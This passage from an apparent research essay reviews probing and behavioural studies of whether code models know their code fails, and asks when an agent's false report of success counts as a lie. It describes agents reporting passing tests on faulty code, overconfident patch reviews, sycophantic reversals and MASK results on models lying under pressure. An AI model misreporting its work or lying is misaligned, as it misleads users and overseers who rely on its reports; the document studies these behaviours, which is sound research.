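Several research groups have found information about correctness in the hidden states of models that write code. It is much harder to say exactly what that information is about, or whether the model uses it.

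### How to train and score a probe

A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the language model, that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that the probe receives part of a hidden state but not the prompt, and compares this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

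To train a probe for correctness, researchers have a model write many programs and run each one against tests. For every program they then have a hidden state (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ) and a label, "pass" or "fail". The simplest probes compute a weighted sum:

> score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights and b until passing programs tend to score higher than failing ones. The language model doesn't change. Researchers then score programs for tasks that weren't in the probe's training data, because otherwise the probe could do well just by recognising the task.

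A probe's accuracy, the share of programs it classifies correctly, can be misleading. If 60 out of 100 programs fail, a probe that labels every program a failure is right 60 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a random passing program scores above a random failing one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three passing programs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failing ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The passing program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one passing and one failing program, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

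The labels come from running the code, so the probe learns to predict what the code does, regardless of what the model believes about it. A model might wrongly believe its code works even when a probe correctly predicts failure from the model's hidden states.

### Programs the model has just written

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) studied five open code models with between 1.3 and 13 billion weights. Each model wrote ten solutions to every problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. The researchers then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from the hidden state at the last token of each answer whether the program was correct. On tasks held back from training, the probe classified 73 to 79 per cent of the programs correctly, depending on the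 model.

When the researchers asked the same models directly whether their code was correct, the models were right only 38 to 68 per cent of the time. These scores are weak evidence that the models knew more than they said, because some models seem to have given the same answer about every program, which reveals very little about what they believed about any particular one. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the probe on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. Code Llama-13B's judgments of its own HumanEval solutions were 41 per cent accurate, the score it would have got by calling all of them correct, since 666 of the 1,640 were correct. Magicoder's judgments were 27 per cent accurate, the score it would have got by calling all of its solutions incorrect. Bui and colleagues blame overconfidence, but that can't explain Magicoder's score.

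A more useful comparison is with classifiers that work from the finished code alone. Bui and colleagues trained two, using other models to encode the code, and they were right 64 to 75 per cent of the time. The probe beat the better of the two by between 1 and 11 percentage points. Much of what the probe picked up was therefore also available without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the code. Some of the probe's remaining advantage may come from the task description, which influences those hidden states but was not given to the other classifiers.

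The probe also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. After training on MBPP, it judged only 56 to 69 per cent of HumanEval programs correctly. Its accuracy was 56 per cent on Magicoder's HumanEval solutions, 73 per cent of which were correct, so labelling every solution correct would have been more accurate.

In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025), Vu, Bui and colleagues suspected that the useful information sits in different places in different models. Their probe learns how much weight to give to several layers and to the first and last tokens of both the whole answer and the code. Across six models, the probe, again trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, was right 63 to 71 per cent of the time. The reasoning model o4-mini, which judged the same programs by reading them, was right 91 to 97 per cent of the time. The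 code therefore contained much more evidence about its correctness than the probe could find in the hidden states.

On tasks from larger software projects, the same probe was right 76 to 87 per cent of the time, but most programs for these tasks failed. The probe was most accurate for DeepSeek Coder-1.3B, but 88 per cent of that model's programs were wrong, so labelling them all wrong would have done at least as well. A classifier that saw only the code text was nearly as accurate as the probe, at 72 to 86 per cent.

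A probe may correctly classify a function as incorrect without detecting its particular fault, as an example from Vu and colleagues shows. Three models were asked for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares, and all three wrote almost identical functions that checked for the sum instead. The earlier probe, trained separately for each model, classified Code Llama's function as incorrect and the other two as correct. It used only the last token of each answer, which was "correctly" for Code Llama and "False" for the other two. If all three probes had detected the confusion of sum and difference, they would have agreed. The newer probe classified all three functions as incorrect.

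### Correct and incorrect programs side by side

Researchers can also compare a correct program with an incorrect one for the same task. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights on such pairs and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They found the direction along which these differences varied most and scored new programs by how far their hidden states lay in that direction.

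The test was to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Using the score from the models' hidden states, the researchers picked the correct program in 41 to 61 per cent of HumanEval tasks and 50 to 56 per cent of BigCodeBench tasks, which use libraries such as numpy. They also had the models state their confidence in each program, either on a seven-step scale or as true or false. With the better of these two methods, they picked the correct program in 25 to 41 per cent of BigCodeBench tasks. On HumanEval, they picked it only 7 per cent of the time using Qwen's stated confidence, compared with 61 per cent using its hidden states.

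This result doesn't tell us much about predictions nobody asked for, because the researchers had in effect asked for one. They prompted the model to consider how correct the code was, ended the prompt just where the model would have to answer, and took the hidden state at that point. A model that assessed the code only when prompted could produce the same result as one that had already assessed it.

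The style of the programs may also have helped distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the incorrect ones were attempts by other language models. When the researchers chose whichever BigCodeBench program the model found most probable, they got the correct one only 5 or 6 per cent of the time, far less often than if they had guessed. So the reference solutions differed from the other programs in how predictable they were, and the hidden states could reflect that difference as well as correctness.

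Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because ranking also helped when all the solutions were sampled from a single model. On HumanEval, choosing the top-ranked solution raised the success rate by 21 per cent on average, compared with taking the model's first answer.

In August 2026, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, published *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, which tested the same four models in 576 combinations of model, data, prompt and method. The neutral prompt contained only a task and a program, with no mention of correctness. Using hidden states averaged over the program's tokens, the researchers could pick the correct BigCodeBench program 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This is much better evidence that information about correctness enters the hidden states without a question. But the model was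 reading programs that the researchers gave it, whereas our agent was writing a report on its own.

The result also depended heavily on the training data. On BigCodeBench, the average over all methods was 52 per cent when the direction came from other BigCodeBench tasks, 35 per cent when it came from MBPP+ (a version of MBPP), and 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, when it came from invented tasks.

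Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to isolate the fault itself. They made one small change to a correct program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept the altered program if it failed its tests. A direction fitted to such pairs distinguished new BigCodeBench programs from their altered copies 83.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But the same direction picked the correct program out of four independent attempts only 19.6 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Choosing a layer to suit this second task raised the figure to 32.9 per cent, still well below the 56.7 per cent for a direction fitted to independent attempts.

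On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to one set of pairs did not work on both tasks. It should have if the models had a single internal mark for "this code is wrong", because either set of pairs should have led the researchers to that mark. A direction fitted to small edits may instead reflect that one line doesn't match the rest of the program, which would be useless for comparing programs that different models wrote in different ways. On HumanEval the loss was much smaller, from 52.8 to 47.6 per cent, so the two kinds of information may overlap more on simple tasks.

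### A signal before there is any code

Bui and colleagues found that probes sometimes did little better after a program was written than before, although a probe that detects a fault in the program should improve once the program exists. For Magicoder, they compared probes at four positions in the model's last layer, from the first token of the answer to the last. The scores, which combine how often the probe's classifications are right with how many cases of each kind it finds, stayed between 0.74 and 0.78.

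Di Cicco (2026), an independent researcher, tested this directly in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. He studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. For each task, he took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. The model then wrote a program for each task, and 178 programs passed their tests while 266 failed.

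He trained a linear probe on four fifths of the tasks to predict these outcomes, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The average AUC was 0.881. Each test set had about 89 tasks, of which roughly 36 passed and 53 failed, so there were about 1,900 pairs of one passing and one failing task. The probe gave the passing task the higher score in about 1,680 of them.

Longer prompts might describe harder tasks, so Di Cicco checked how much prompt length alone could explain. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt had an AUC of 0.657. He then removed the influence of length from the hidden states by fitting a straight line that predicted each of their 2,560 numbers from prompt length, and subtracting the prediction. The probe's AUC fell only to 0.842. More flexible models of prompt length also did no better than 0.657, so the probe was using information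 other than prompt length.

Task difficulty is an obvious candidate, and Di Cicco didn't control for it. A made-up division of his 444 tasks shows how far difficulty alone could go. Suppose 200 tasks were easy, and the model passed 150 of them, while the other 244 were hard and it passed 28. A classifier that knew only whether a task was easy or hard would rank a passing easy task above a failing hard one, and treat tasks of equal difficulty as ties. Its AUC would be

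> (150/178)(216/266) + ½[(150/178)(50/266) + (28/178)(216/266)] ≈ 0.83.

This is nearly as good as the probe, and the classifier knows nothing about any program.

The model's repair attempts also suggest that many of these tasks were beyond it. After each failure, Di Cicco showed the model its code and the error message and asked for a fix, up to five attempts in all. It solved only 20 of the 266 tasks. Our agent's mistake in `median` is different, because the model would recognise it at once and could fix it with one line. A signal that predicts failure on tasks a model can't do might not appear when the model makes a slip on a task it can do.

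The probe can't have detected a belief about the program the model went on to write, because that program didn't exist yet. The model samples its tokens, so it could have written different programs from the same hidden state, some with faults that others lacked. At most, the signal predicted whether the model would succeed. Similarly, a student can expect to get an exam question wrong without having any opinion about the third line of an answer she hasn't written.

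Such an expectation could still affect what she believes later. If she expects to fail, writes an answer and has no reason to think it went better than usual, she has grounds for thinking the answer is wrong. An agent that represented its own likely failure would have similar grounds for doubting its code, but it would have to draw that conclusion before it believed the code was wrong. Di Cicco's experiment doesn't test whether a model does this, because it stops before the model begins to write.

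### Hard tasks, odd code and failing tests

A probe that predicts failure might be responding to at least four things: the difficulty of the task, unusual-looking code, a fault somewhere in the code, or failure on one particular input. Only the last would show that the agent had predicted that its own test would fail. The table shows what a probe would predict if it had access to only one of these.

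| What the probe responds to | `median`, tested on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | `median`, tested on `[1, 2, 3]` | A correct function in an odd style, tested on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | Pass, because medians are easy | Pass | Pass |
| Unusual-looking code | Pass, because the code looks normal | Pass | Fail |
| A fault somewhere in the function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Failure on the input in the test | Fail | Pass | Pass |

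Bui and colleagues had the models sort HumanEval tasks by difficulty and found that their probe did well on easy and hard tasks but markedly worse on medium ones. This is some evidence that the probe mainly detects difficulty, since an easy task predicts success, a hard one predicts failure, and a medium one predicts neither. Bui and colleagues suggest that the hidden states capture the model's confidence, which would also fit this pattern.

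Difficulty could also explain why the probe seemed to work across programming languages. When trained on solutions in some languages and tested on another, it scored 0.75 on average and 0.88 on TypeScript. Because HumanEval's problems are the same in every language, the training data already included each test problem, along with information about how often the model failed at it.

None of these experiments tested for failure on a specific input. Bui and colleagues counted a program as incorrect if it failed any of the benchmark's tests, so at best their probe learned to detect that a program had a fault somewhere. Its results suggest that failures that depend on the input may be especially hard to detect. The probe did worst on programs that failed because they used an index beyond the end of a list, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.82 for incorrect programs overall. Bui and colleagues note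 that such errors often depend on the input, whereas an undefined variable is visible in the code itself. This group had only 19 programs, so the difference could be due to chance.

For the Collatz function, a probe might predict failure for a reason unrelated to the number 97. Programs with an arbitrary hard-coded limit may often be wrong, and a hidden state could encode the presence of such a limit even if the model had computed none of the hundred steps. If the probe predicted failure equally strongly for `steps(6)`, which needs only eight steps, we would know that it was not tracking the test's outcome.

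### Information the model has and information it uses

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. It matters because the representation should help explain the model's success. A probe that misses very obscure faults could still meet this condition. The right test set here would consist of mistakes like the one in `median`, which the model identifies immediately when asked. The probe studies used whatever mistakes the models happened to make, so their figures mix mistakes of this kind with ones the model might never have recognised.

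High accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects truth either. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes from another group that identified true statements with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had found something other than truth that coincided with it in the original sentences.

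Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and to stay the same when only the wording changes. If it marks "the test passes" as true, it should mark "the test fails" as false. Renaming `xs` to `numbers` in `median` should not change it. The code results on rewording are encouraging. When Ribeiro and colleagues had another model rewrite the faulty programs while keeping the same error, their direction still distinguished correct from faulty programs 81.7 per cent of the time. They didn't test whether it respected negation, or whether it marked "fails" as true when it marked "returns 3" and "expects 2.5" as true.

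Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that the same decoding method should work in different domains. The code probes do worst on this criterion, since a direction found on one set of programming tasks can do no better than guessing on another. A person who believes that one function is broken and another is fine has the same kind of attitude to both, even if the functions come from different textbooks. The model might have several narrower representations, such as one for edited programs and another for unsuitable algorithms, but then it would be harder to justify calling any of them the model's belief that its code is wrong.

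**Use** is the condition that matters most for our question. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an internal representation of truth as a way for the model to tag a sentence as true or false and then rely on that tag to work out what to write. A probe can show that such a tag might exist, but not that the model relies on it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that probes can score highly on a property that the model doesn't use.

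The hidden states for a program probably contain enough information to recover its text. In the extreme case, a sufficiently powerful probe could recover the text, run the program and output the result, so the prediction would be entirely the probe's work. Linear probes can't do this, which is why researchers often prefer them. Bui, Vu and their colleagues used small neural networks, and Vu and colleagues found that a simpler linear classifier worked about as well, so the probes were probably not doing much calculation of their own. But even a linear probe can combine clues that the model never combines. For example, it might predict failure by adding up the signals for "short function", "hard-coded limit" and "unfamiliar library".

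Engineers can use this information whether or not the model does. Bui and colleagues had models write several candidate programs and used their probe to choose the most promising, which improved success rates by about 7 per cent on average. For DeepSeek Coder-6.7B on held-out tasks, the rate rose from 63 to 67 per cent. The probe should have helped less if the model already made full use of the same information. This is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a model might have the information only after it has finished writing, when it is too late to choose different code.

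To test for use, researchers would have to change the hidden states and observe what happens, as others did with the Othello network and with GPT-J's record of the Eiffel Tower. The code experiments described above only read them. If v is a direction that seems to represent failure, one can replace a hidden state h with

> h′ = h + αv

while the model writes its report, where a positive α should strengthen the prediction of failure and a negative one should weaken it. If the model used the prediction, a positive α should make it more likely to admit a problem, run the test or repair the function. Pushing the hidden state equally far in a random direction should have no such effect.

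If intervening on the direction changed only the agent's report, the result would be ambiguous. The direction might just make words like "fail" more likely, which would make it one of Dennett's assent-inducers. The evidence would be stronger if the same intervention led the agent to average the two middle numbers or stop calling `median` elsewhere, since neither involves the word "fail". The intervention should also not change how the agent treats its other functions.

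### What would show that the model had predicted the failure

To find out whether the quick case was really a computed case, with the prediction present only in the hidden states, we could start with many short functions, each with one test that passes and one that fails. We would keep the functions for which the model immediately gives the right answer however we ask. The two tests in each pair would share the same task and code, so a probe could not succeed by detecting difficulty, style or a general fault.

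We would then train the probe on sessions in which someone asks the model about the test, using the model's answers as labels instead of the real outcomes. If some of those answers were wrong, the probe would have to learn to detect when the model predicts failure, whether or not the code fails. Finally, we would apply the probe to sessions in which nobody asks and the agent reports success. Since a later question can't affect the report's hidden states, the model would have made any prediction found there without being asked.

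Even if we found the prediction at one token, the model might have made it while writing the test and then done nothing with it. We would also need to check whether the prediction was still available when the model wrote the report, and whether removing it at the earlier tokens changed the later output. The effect might be too small to change the agent's wording. The agent could write "the test passes" with or without the prediction, but the model also assigns probabilities to alternatives such as "the test should pass". If removing the prediction made "passes" more likely and "should pass" less likely, the prediction had been influencing the report even though the wording stayed the same.

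With a result like this, the false report would look much more like the one in the computed case, and both Audi and the representationalist could say that the model believed its code fails. If changing the prediction had no effect on what the agent did, neither should call it a belief.

A failure to find the prediction would be harder to interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues got their best results on BigCodeBench by averaging over the whole program, but on HumanEval by using the last token, so researchers can easily miss a prediction by checking the wrong tokens. The evidence for no prediction would be much stronger if the same probe, at the same layer, found nothing at any token of the report but clearly detected the prediction a few tokens into the question "Does this test pass?".

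## What models say, bet and do when asked about their code

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, which most users of coding agents don't have, but anyone can ask the model a question. The quick case assumes that the model would predict the failure if asked, but its answer may depend on how the question is asked. It may matter whether the model has to answer at once or can work through the program first, whether the question is neutral or leading, and whether it goes to the agent that wrote the code or to a fresh copy that has never seen the session.

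### Predicting what a program returns

The usual test comes from CRUXEval (2024), a benchmark in which a model reads a short Python function and an input, then predicts the output without running the code. Comparing its predictions with and without written reasoning roughly measures how many it can make quickly and how many take more computation.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) compares the two for several recent models. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly right, counting missing answers as wrong.

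| Model | High reasoning | Reasoning off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 24.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.8 | 8.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39.3 | 6.3 | 33.0 |

The difference between a model's accuracy with and without reasoning is the minimum share of predictions it got right only with reasoning. If reasoning never turned a right answer into a wrong one, GPT-5.6 Sol got about a quarter of the predictions right without reasoning, about half right only with reasoning, and the remaining quarter wrong either way.

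The proportions would differ for other programs. In the strongest setting, accuracy was 93 per cent for final outputs on short inputs, 77 per cent for final outputs on longer inputs, and about 65 per cent when the model had to give the program's state partway through a run.

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) points out that models sometimes keep thinking when told not to, so the scores without reasoning may include some predictions that weren't quick. But predicting an exact output is often harder than predicting that a test fails. For example, a model could see that `median` always returns an item from the list, and that 2.5 isn't in `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, without working out which item it returns.

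Training also affects which predictions a model can make quickly. According to *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 37.8 per cent of CRUXEval's outputs right when it answered directly, and 49.3 per cent after further training on direct answers. Models that learned to write out a program's execution did much better still. One model could therefore quickly predict the output of a function that another would have to work through step by step.

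A model may get the answer wrong even when it writes out its reasoning. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025), which tests models on tracing simple programs, found that models sometimes miscopied a list from one step to the next or skipped a step. In the Collatz case, one arithmetic error could put the model on a different sequence that reaches 1 in fewer than 100 steps, and it would then predict that the test passes.

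These experiments show what a model is ready to conclude, which for Audi is only a disposition to believe. They can't show that it had reached the conclusion earlier, because the model first sees the program in the same prompt as the request for a prediction.

### Judging finished patches

Users are more likely to ask whether code works than what it returns for one input. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult tasks in real software projects. A second agent, running the same model, then read each patch (the proposed change to the code) and estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could explore the project but not run the tests.

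The estimates were far too high. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches a 73 per cent chance of success on average, but only 35 per cent succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77 and 22 per cent, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61 and 27 per cent. The reviewers also barely distinguished good patches from bad ones, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

The reviewers gave 72 per cent of the failing patches at least a 70 per cent chance of success. So for most of these patches, the model would not have predicted failure if asked in the ordinary way. A false report about such a patch probably comes from a model that is wrong about its code, unlike the model in the quick case.

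Some of this optimism might come from models favouring their own work, so Kaddour and colleagues also had them judge patches by other models. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher, but Gemini preferred GPT's patches to its own by 19 points. The models were overconfident whoever had written the patch.

A model may answer more accurately when asked about a particular requirement. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Nghi Bui (2026) of Google found that models' confidence was much more accurate for a single requirement than for a whole patch, which fails if the model has missed one edge case. An agent might say that `median` is correct, then predict a failure when someone mentions `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. We therefore need to specify the question before saying that the agent would have predicted the failure if asked.

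We also need to specify which agent is asked, because a fresh copy may judge a patch differently from the agent that wrote it. Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the agents doing the work. After every tool call on a set of 500 software tasks, and again after the agent submitted its answer, they asked it how likely it was to succeed.

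The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after their first step. Asking an agent for estimates during the work can show what it was ready to say before it wrote its report, but it might not have made those predictions unprompted.

### When a hint or a complaint changes the answer

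Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The share of failing patches rated at 70 per cent or more fell from 72 to 45 per cent. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85 per cent chance of success because it looked sensible. A reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would leave the new field out of the output, and gave the patch 25 per cent.

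This looks like the unstable case, but the bug-hunting reviewers also took more steps, 23 on average instead of 13. Some may have changed their answers because they had examined more of the code, which would make their cases closer to the costly case.

The instruction could also make a model more pessimistic without helping it find faults. GPT's estimates fell by about 12 points on failing patches and 11 on successful ones. Claude's fell by 16 and 8 points, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. The larger drops on failing patches suggest that these two models found some real faults, although the samples were too small to rule out chance.

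Bui tested something closer to the unstable case. Five Gemini models judged whether a patch met each of its requirements, then received a complaint that mentioned no failing example. They reversed their verdicts on 12.2 per cent of the requirements that the patch did meet (744 of 6,074). Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the patch met the requirement, so the complaint didn't help them find faults.

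On one of the two benchmarks, the rate of reversals ranged from 28 per cent for the smallest model to 9 per cent for Gemini 4.0 Argon, the newest. The other benchmark showed no clear trend. These figures suggest that even recent models make unstable judgments about code fairly often, though in a minority of cases. But the figures cover only requirements that the patch met, whereas our unstable case also involves a friendly question about bad code.

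Misleading text in the program might have a similar effect. *CodeCrash* (2025) presents models' reasoning about code as fragile when the code contains misleading natural language. If an agent adds the comment "works for lists of any length" to `median`, later questions about the function are not entirely neutral, whether they are put to that agent or to a fresh copy.

Asking the same question repeatedly won't reveal that a model's answer depends on the wording, because such a model gives the same answer to the same wording nearly every time. The frontier models in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) rarely contradicted themselves when researchers repeated a question. To detect this dependence on wording, researchers have to vary the wording while keeping the code and the amount of reasoning the same.

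A model's answer can depend as much on what it wrote earlier as on the question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer.

In a blog post, Wilder asks whether the believer is the base model, the model with its system prompt, or the model with a whole conversation. For a belief about `median`, the believer has to include the conversation, since the weights contain nothing about this function. Researchers should therefore copy the agent's whole session at the moment of the report and question the copies. Each copy could be asked in different words, without seeing the other copies' questions. The copies could still form their predictions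 in response to being asked.

### Bets on code and choices elsewhere

A model's choices may reveal more than its statements. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts to write programs that paid 1 dollar for a success and charged 1 dollar for a failure. To make money, a model should therefore accept a contract if it believes it is more likely to succeed than to fail. Each model received a series of nine offers and had to accept or decline each one and estimate its chance of success. The researchers selected the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them.

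The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated odds, but those odds were too high. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many contracts at the end of a series as at the start, and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half after learning from its failures, which raised its profits, though its stated odds fell much less than its acceptance rate.

Barkan and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude was averse to risk. Claude's confidence may also have fallen below its stated level, with only its choices showing the drop. As with the false report, we can't infer a belief from a choice without knowing the model's preferences.

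The model also made these bets before writing any code, so they concern its ability to do a task, not a fault in a finished program. It had to give both a number and a decision on each offer, so it may have made one fit the other.

*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) gives a model two existing programs. The model picks the one it is more confident about and predicts its output. In the prompt's worked example, the chosen program is the one that resembles a familiar function. A model that chose this way might well pick `median`, whose familiar appearance makes its fault easy to miss.

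Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for probabilities and choices in separate conversations so that the stated probability wouldn't influence the choice. Their tasks were medical diagnoses, but their test would also suit code. If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has about an outcome, its choices shouldn't improve our prediction of that outcome once we know the probability.

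Suppose an agent gives each of 100 functions an 80 per cent chance of passing, and 80 do pass. Its stated odds look perfectly calibrated. In earlier sessions, though, when nobody had asked about the odds, it chose to test 40 of these functions. Of those 40, 16 fail (40 per cent), compared with 4 of the other 60 (about 7 per cent). Its choices contained information about failure that its stated odds left out.

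In the medical tasks, every model's choices contained some information about the outcome that its stated probabilities did not. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by about 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, where some of the reductions could have been due to chance.

Among the designs that use only behaviour, this one comes closest to detecting a belief held before anyone asked, provided researchers study choices the agent makes during ordinary work, such as whether to run a test. But the agent might test long functions more often, and long functions might fail more often, without the agent having predicted anything about a particular function. Researchers would therefore have to compare functions of similar length and difficulty. They would also need many functions, so they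 would learn about the agent's general tendencies rather than what it believed about `median` on one occasion.

Smolin and Wilder looked for coherence across a wider range of questions. They gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and experiments in social science. Some prompts asked for probabilities, and others asked for decisions or offered bets. They then checked whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all its answers.

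This worked well for the strongest models. When researchers estimated the number from one kind of answer and used it to rank answers of the other kind, they got the order right about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. For the best models, simply asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of this predictive power. Weaker models, but mostly not the strongest ones, often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt presented the decision as a bet, even if the stakes were equivalent.

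This supports asking a capable model what it thinks, but other experiments have found large gaps between what models say and do. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), models faced questions that nobody could answer from the evidence provided. Adding more of this evidence made them 48 percentage points more likely to commit to an answer, but moved their stated probabilities only about 3 points further from 50 per cent.

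The two results may be compatible, because Smolin and Wilder kept the evidence about each case the same and changed what they asked. A coding agent that has just finished a task is more like the models that received extra evidence. Its context is full of plans and plausible code, which might make it more likely to report success without changing the odds it would state by much.

A model's stated confidence may also depend on when it is asked. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models reasoning about where to move in simple grid worlds. The models reported less uncertainty as they got closer to a decision, but changes in their reported beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in the moves they preferred. If coding agents behave similarly, one that has just reported success may sound more certain than it would have a few steps earlier.

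### How MASK decides what a model believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure to mislead with what it says without that pressure. It contains about 1,500 scenarios that might lead a model to make a false statement. In one version of the test, the model writes something under pressure, and researchers extract its position, called S, on a particular claim, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020.

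They then ask neutral questions about the same claim to find the model's belief, B. They ask the main question three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief". If S and B differ, they record a lie, assuming that the scenario gave the model the intention to mislead. They don't count a model as lying if it has no consistent belief or avoids taking a position under pressure.

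By this measure, GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent of the scenarios and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Larger models were more often consistent in their answers to the neutral questions, which suggests the method detects something more stable than a response to one prompt.

For most facts about the world, it matters little that the model is asked the neutral questions in a separate conversation. It learned what it knows about US poverty in training, and its weights are the same in both conversations, so a neutral answer is good evidence of what it already knew when it was under pressure. But its weights can't contain information about a function it wrote a few minutes ago. If a fresh copy reads `median` and predicts a failure, it has worked this out for itself, and the agent that wrote the report may not have done so.

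According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of MASK's six types of scenario gives the model private facts in its instructions and skips the belief questions because the facts are already in the context. The same reasoning would apply to the computed case, where the context contains the prediction that the test fails, but not to the quick case, where the context contains the code but not that prediction.

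If we nevertheless used MASK's neutral questions on all four cases, we would record a belief that the code fails for the computed and quick cases, since the answers are consistent. In the costly case, the result would depend on whether the model could write out its reasoning before answering. The unstable case would count as "no belief" only if the questions included wordings that led to different answers. If we just asked "What is wrong with this function?" three times, the model would consistently answer that the code fails, and MASK would count that as a belief.

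### Asking afterwards whether a report was true

One could instead ask the model afterwards whether its earlier statement was true. Ren and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. After it had responded under pressure, they told it to step out of its role and asked whether it had been honest. Its answers agreed with MASK's classification in 83.6 per cent of the cases classified as honest or as lies.

The agreement supports MASK's classifications of general knowledge, but a coding agent's confession would be harder to interpret. Both the agent and the user can check whether it ran the test by looking at the commands in its context. But there may be no such record of what the agent believed when it wrote the report, and it may claim to have known all along about a fault it has only just found.

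The same problem would arise in a game of twenty questions. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) has a model secretly choose an object, answer yes-or-no questions about it and keep to its choice throughout. If the model named a suitable object at the end, its statement would be the same whether it had chosen that object at the start or had only then looked for one that fitted its answers.

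A record made earlier would avoid some of these problems. Bui had agents list their main claims and their confidence in each before they read a user's complaint, and told them how to use the list when deciding whether to revise their work. In a test on reports and calculations, agents without a list spoiled 54.7 per cent of good drafts in response to mistaken complaints. The figure was 12.0 per cent for agents who wrote the list before the complaint and 45.3 per cent for those who wrote it afterwards. The complaint seems to have influenced what agents wrote about their earlier work.

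If a coding agent made a list just before its report, the list would show what the agent was ready to say at that point, and nothing the user said later could change the list. But making the list might prompt the agent to check the code for the first time. The agent might then repair the function and so never make the false report.

Researchers could compare the agent's confessions with the judgments of fresh copies, without making the agent keep a list. They would show the copies the same code and report but not the rest of the session, and require both the agent and the copies to answer immediately. If the copies find the same faults, the agent may have found them only when someone asked. If the agent regularly admits to faults that the copies miss, it is probably using something from the session. Researchers could then look for it in the written reasoning and, if it isn't there, in the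 hidden states. In the quick case, a fresh copy would find the fault in `median` immediately, so a confession would be almost no evidence of what the agent believed when it wrote its report.

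## When a false report about code is a lie

A confession is weak evidence of what an agent believed when it wrote its report. That makes it hard to call the report a lie, because lying depends on the speaker's beliefs as well as on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which you lie to someone if you tell them something you believe to be false and intend them to believe it.

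On the traditional definition, a lie doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else, but the guards find him in the cemetery. The prisoner still lied by this definition. An agent that expects its test to fail but reports that it passes also lies, even if the test does pass. Some philosophers count only false statements as lies, but this doesn't affect our four cases because every report in them is false.

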